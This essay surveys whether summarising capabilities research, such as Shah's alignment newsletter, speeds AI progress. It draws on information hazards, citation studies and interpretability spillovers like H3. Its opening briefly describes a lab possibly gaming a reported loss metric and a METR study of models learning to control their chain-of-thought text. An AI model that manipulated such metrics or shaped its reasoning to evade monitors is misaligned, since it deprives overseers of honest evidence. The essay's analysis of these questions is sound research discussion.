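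METR's researchers have since offered a hypothesis for why the loss broke from its earlier trend when two broader indexes of capability did not. They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Outsiders also depend on the company to report its loss honestly. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, which would give them a reason to manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately crude example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to text that contains a Z. They expect subtler tricks, and think technical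 auditors may have to inspect the training algorithms and data.

Researchers can still learn a lot from public evidence about what models can do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. Epoch AI reported this in April, seven months before OpenAI released its loss figures. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

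Learning how the models work is harder, but outsiders can reconstruct some of it at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. Somebody who read only about new architectures and training algorithms would have followed the smaller contribution. The proportions may differ at the largest laboratories, which train with far more computing power and their own data.

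For an alignment researcher, running an experiment can be a better use of time than more reading. In April 2026, METR published a study of whether models can control what they write in their chains of thought, as part of *Notes*, its list of rougher research updates. The researchers gave four reasoning models a small amount of extra training in following instructions about their written reasoning. On tasks unlike the training tasks, the models' average success rate at controlling that reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. OpenAI's study of how training affects this ability came out seven months later.

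## Whether summarising capabilities research helps to spread it

An alignment researcher who reads a capabilities paper and tells nobody about it does not speed up AI development. Summarising the paper in public might speed it up if the summary reaches people who build AI systems, and publishing a new way to make systems more capable is even more likely to do so. The objection about drawing attention to capabilities therefore applies mostly to what researchers write and much less to what they read privately, though anyone who gets a good idea from a paper will be tempted to share it.

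In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. An attention hazard is an information hazard that comes from drawing attention to an idea, even if it is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options and doesn't know which would work best, so pointing out the most potent ones saves them much of the search. For example, a government that talks mostly about defending against viral attacks may suggest to an enemy that viral weapons are promising. Capabilities researchers have a search problem too, because they have far more papers than time to read them and most new ideas don't work.

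*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externality" for a side effect of safety research, the gain in general ability that comes when a researcher improves a model's safety score partly by making the model more capable. One of its examples is training language models on people's preferences, which can make the models generally smarter because people prefer smarter models. Writing a summary doesn't involve training a model, so it has no externality of this kind, although it can bring such research to more readers.

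A summary speeds up capabilities research only if it reaches someone who can use the result and wasn't about to find it anyway. That person must then act on it, and their work must speed up progress enough to matter. If any of these conditions is very unlikely to be met, the harm is also very unlikely.

### Who read the newsletter

A reader of Shah's 2019 retrospective asked what rules the newsletter should have about information hazards, and what Shah had done about GPT-2. OpenAI had announced the language model two months earlier but held back the full version for fear of misuse. Shah replied that he wrote only about public documents, so he didn't think the concern applied. He could imagine amplifying something that its author should not have published, but he thought this would be rare and that he could use his discretion. He wasn't sure what the reader was asking about GPT-2, and pointed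 to the newsletter issue that covered it.

Eight years earlier, Bostrom had rejected the argument that discussing public documents does no harm, arguing that further discussion draws more attention to a public idea. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because people infer that a secret must be valuable. Leaving a well-known result like GPT-2 out of a summary would probably have achieved nothing.

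The reader then pointed out that the newsletter was becoming a main source of news about alignment research, so it might greatly amplify what it covered. Shah agreed that it did so among safety researchers, but thought its effect on everyone else was much weaker. He also thought information hazards were most worrying when they spread outside the safety community.

That is a better defence, but it depends on who subscribed. In the same retrospective, Shah described looking up 25 subscribers picked at random. Nine had some visible connection to existential risk (risks to humanity's long-term future), three were students, two were involved with AI startups, and six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk. He couldn't easily find the other five.

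The startup people and the unconnected researchers, who may be the ones to worry about, made up 8 of the 25 people in the sample. That suggests about 280 of the newsletter's 889 subscribers, though with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 150 to 460. Typically, 10 to 15% of all subscribers clicked on at least one link in an issue. If these outsiders clicked at the same rate, 30 to 40 of them did so per issue, and many of the links were to alignment work. More would have read a summary without clicking, but anyone who wanted to build on a result would have needed the paper.

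Shah wanted some capabilities researchers to read the newsletter. He valued its effect on the reputation of AI safety among AI researchers, and when a volunteer began translating it into Mandarin, he hoped that more Chinese AI researchers would read it. He therefore couldn't rely on capabilities researchers not seeing it, but he could still argue that its capabilities section told them nothing new.

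### Whether they would have missed the papers

Shah's sources suggest they wouldn't have missed much. In 2019 he found papers through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site for finding new preprints. Somebody else had usually publicised a paper before he did.

Machine learning researchers also had much faster sources. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two Twitter accounts that regularly share new papers with large audiences. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK shared 9,171 papers and Aran Komatsuzaki shared 1,273. They shared half of the papers within 24 hours of release and 95% within a week. A startup engineer who first learned about Chinchilla from Shah's summary, four months after the paper came out, would have been well behind the rest of the field. The risk of spreading capabilities research is greater with a paper that nobody else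 has noticed, especially if the summary explains why it matters.

Publicity may still affect which papers researchers use. Weissburg and colleagues compared each shared paper with an unshared one from the same year and venue, on a similar topic and by similarly prominent authors. The median paper shared by AK had 24 citations, against 14 for its comparison group, and the median paper shared by Komatsuzaki had 31, against 12. Where review scores were available, they were about equal for shared and unshared papers. But someone who reads thousands of papers may recognise influential work that reviewers underrate, in which case the shared papers would have been cited more anyway. When Weissburg and colleagues used the review scores to correct for hidden differences like this, the estimated effect of sharing shrank but did not disappear.

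Randomised experiments avoid this problem, and they have found less of an effect. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024), eleven life scientists, most with large followings, tweeted about 110 randomly chosen papers. Each paper had four untweeted controls from the same journal and month. In the five journals with daily download figures, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the day after. Three years later the tweeted papers had 7% or 12% more citations, depending on the database, and neither difference was statistically significant. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, a neurosurgery journal randomised 177 articles and found that a single post from its own account changed neither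 citations nor downloads.

Machine learning moves faster than ecology or neurosurgery, and AK has a far larger audience than the scientists in these experiments, so publicity may matter more in machine learning. Shah's newsletter, however, was closer in scale to the experiments. The average tweet in Branch and colleagues' study got about 3,000 views and 18 clicks, and a typical issue of the newsletter got around 950 opens in 2021, when it was larger. Publicity on that scale can get people to look at a paper, but there is little evidence that it leads them to build on the paper. If a summary does lead researchers to build on a paper, it speeds up their work only by the time they would otherwise have taken to find the paper.

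### When alignment research helps capabilities

Nobody seems to have published a measured case of a safety audience, or a summary written for one, speeding up capabilities research. In the closest documented case, capabilities researchers read new interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) directly rather than in summary. Researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this work in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve state space models, an alternative to the usual Transformer design.

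Fu and colleagues wanted to know why state space models were worse than Transformers at language. They used two small tests based on abilities that the Anthropic team considered central to how Transformers learn from a prompt. In one, the model sees a string of symbols with a special marker in it, and when the marker appears again, the model has to recall the symbol that followed it the first time. Two existing state space models got 36% and 7% right, while a model with attention, the Transformer's method of comparing words, got 100%. Fu and colleagues then designed a layer, H3, that could remember and compare symbols, and it also scored 100%.

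The improvement carried over to ordinary web text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.0 for H3 and 20.6 for a Transformer of similar size, while the earlier state space models scored 24.0 and 24.9. A hybrid with two attention layers did better than the Transformer, at 19.6. H3 is also better suited to long texts, because doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation of attention but only slightly more than doubles that of H3.

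Alignment research clearly contributed to this result, but whether it sped up progress at the frontier is less clear. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, thought in 2023 that H3 should not change anyone's mind much, because as far as he knew no advance inspired by interpretability had contributed to the best models. That may not be true of later models. Fu and colleagues might also have found the weakness without Anthropic's paper, since one of their two tests came from older work.

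Nate Soares of MIRI expects such spillovers. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he predicts that anyone who understood a modern AI system in detail would find a mess of coincidences and hacks. Untangling the mess well enough to direct the system would also show how to make it more efficient. He guesses that the first big capabilities gains would come before the first big alignment gains, so alignment would always be catching up. Soares does not think that more time for alignment research would solve this, and would rather the world stopped building more capable AI and looked for another route.

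Christopher Potts of Stanford partly supports Soares's premise, though he welcomes the result. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he credits sustained study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements, and wants more methods for turning analysis into better models. He adds that this work may have been informal and guided by intuition, unlike most interpretability research, so it is weaker evidence of what alignment researchers' own methods will produce.

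If Soares is right, the alignment papers were probably the riskiest items in Shah's newsletter, because capabilities researchers were less likely to have seen them already. Dropping the "Other progress in AI" section would therefore have done little to reduce the risk.

In 2023 Chan and Marius Hobbhahn argued that researchers should decide case by case whether to publish interpretability work, by comparing how much it would help alignment with how much it would help capabilities. A researcher can send a document to a few trusted colleagues, post it on an alignment forum, release it as a preprint or submit it to a conference, and each option reaches more people outside alignment than the one before. Chan and Hobbhahn recommended publishing work widely if it had little potential to advance capabilities, and at first showing the rest only to a few trusted people and organisations. A newsletter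 that summarises a forum post for a much larger audience can undo the author's choice of a small one, but this concern hardly applies to a paper that DeepMind has already publicised.

They also warned that a few findings will have most of the impact, so a run of harmless publications is poor evidence that the next one will be harmless. The same caution applies to Shah's view that hazardous items would be rare. Still, some of the researchers they consulted thought people worry too much. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, said that newcomers especially should relax, and that which research people choose to do matters more than whether they publish it.

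### Sharing what models can do

Paul Christiano defended sharing that goes further than summarising papers. In 2023 he argued that researchers should publish tests of what language models can do, along with the results and descriptions of the models' strengths and weaknesses. He thought this would reduce risk even if it increased investment in AI, because developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions and governments are more likely to act once they understand what the models can do. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

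Christiano gave several reasons for thinking that this downside was fairly small. One was that published tests are most useful to people outside the field, because language model developers already have a good sense of what the models can do. That argument applies even more strongly to a summary of a paper those developers could already have read. He also argued that speeding up AI agents in 2023 would use up easy improvements and so slow progress later. This second argument is weaker now, because it assumed that companies were investing little in agents.

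Many senior people in the field seem to have agreed with him about sharing. Later in 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked 47 of them whether it would be good to fund better measurements of language models' abilities, which she expected to bring superhuman AI sooner. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Soares was one of the four, partly because he feared that tests would give a false sense of security. A critic objected that Cotra had chosen the respondents and had influence over funding in the field, and that the survey was not anonymous. Some respondents may have been reluctant to oppose her, although 11 of them said their first instinct was to feel torn.

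Nobody seems to have published a statement in 2025 or 2026 about the risk of summarising papers that are already public. The more recent concern is about what companies disclose. One critic of a proposal to make laboratories release internal metrics thought the releases would speed up competitors by pointing them in the right research direction and helping them raise money. Pachocki hesitated over publishing OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026 for a similar reason. Unlike a newsletter about published papers, those disclosures give competitors information they could not have looked up.

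### Learning capabilities skills

Some people worry that even learning to do capabilities research will speed it up. In a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter thought this worry mostly harmed the people who had it. He advised alignment researchers to spend six months trying to set a record on an Atari benchmark, because they would learn far more from testing new ideas than from reading about old ones. Most of his own ideas had failed or turned out not to be new, and he thought that people who never tested theirs would overestimate both their own influence and how close advanced AI was. He argued that one bright PhD student leaving the field would have about zero effect on when advanced AI arrived.

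Another participant objected that this last argument would apply equally to alignment work, because one person's expected effect on alignment is also close to zero. He agreed that researchers should try out their ideas, but said that anyone who found a real advance could choose not to publish it. He also suggested reimplementing existing results, as Olsson and Ziegler had advised newcomers to do, and checking how robust they are. Testing an original idea is slightly riskier, but most of the risk comes from publishing the result.
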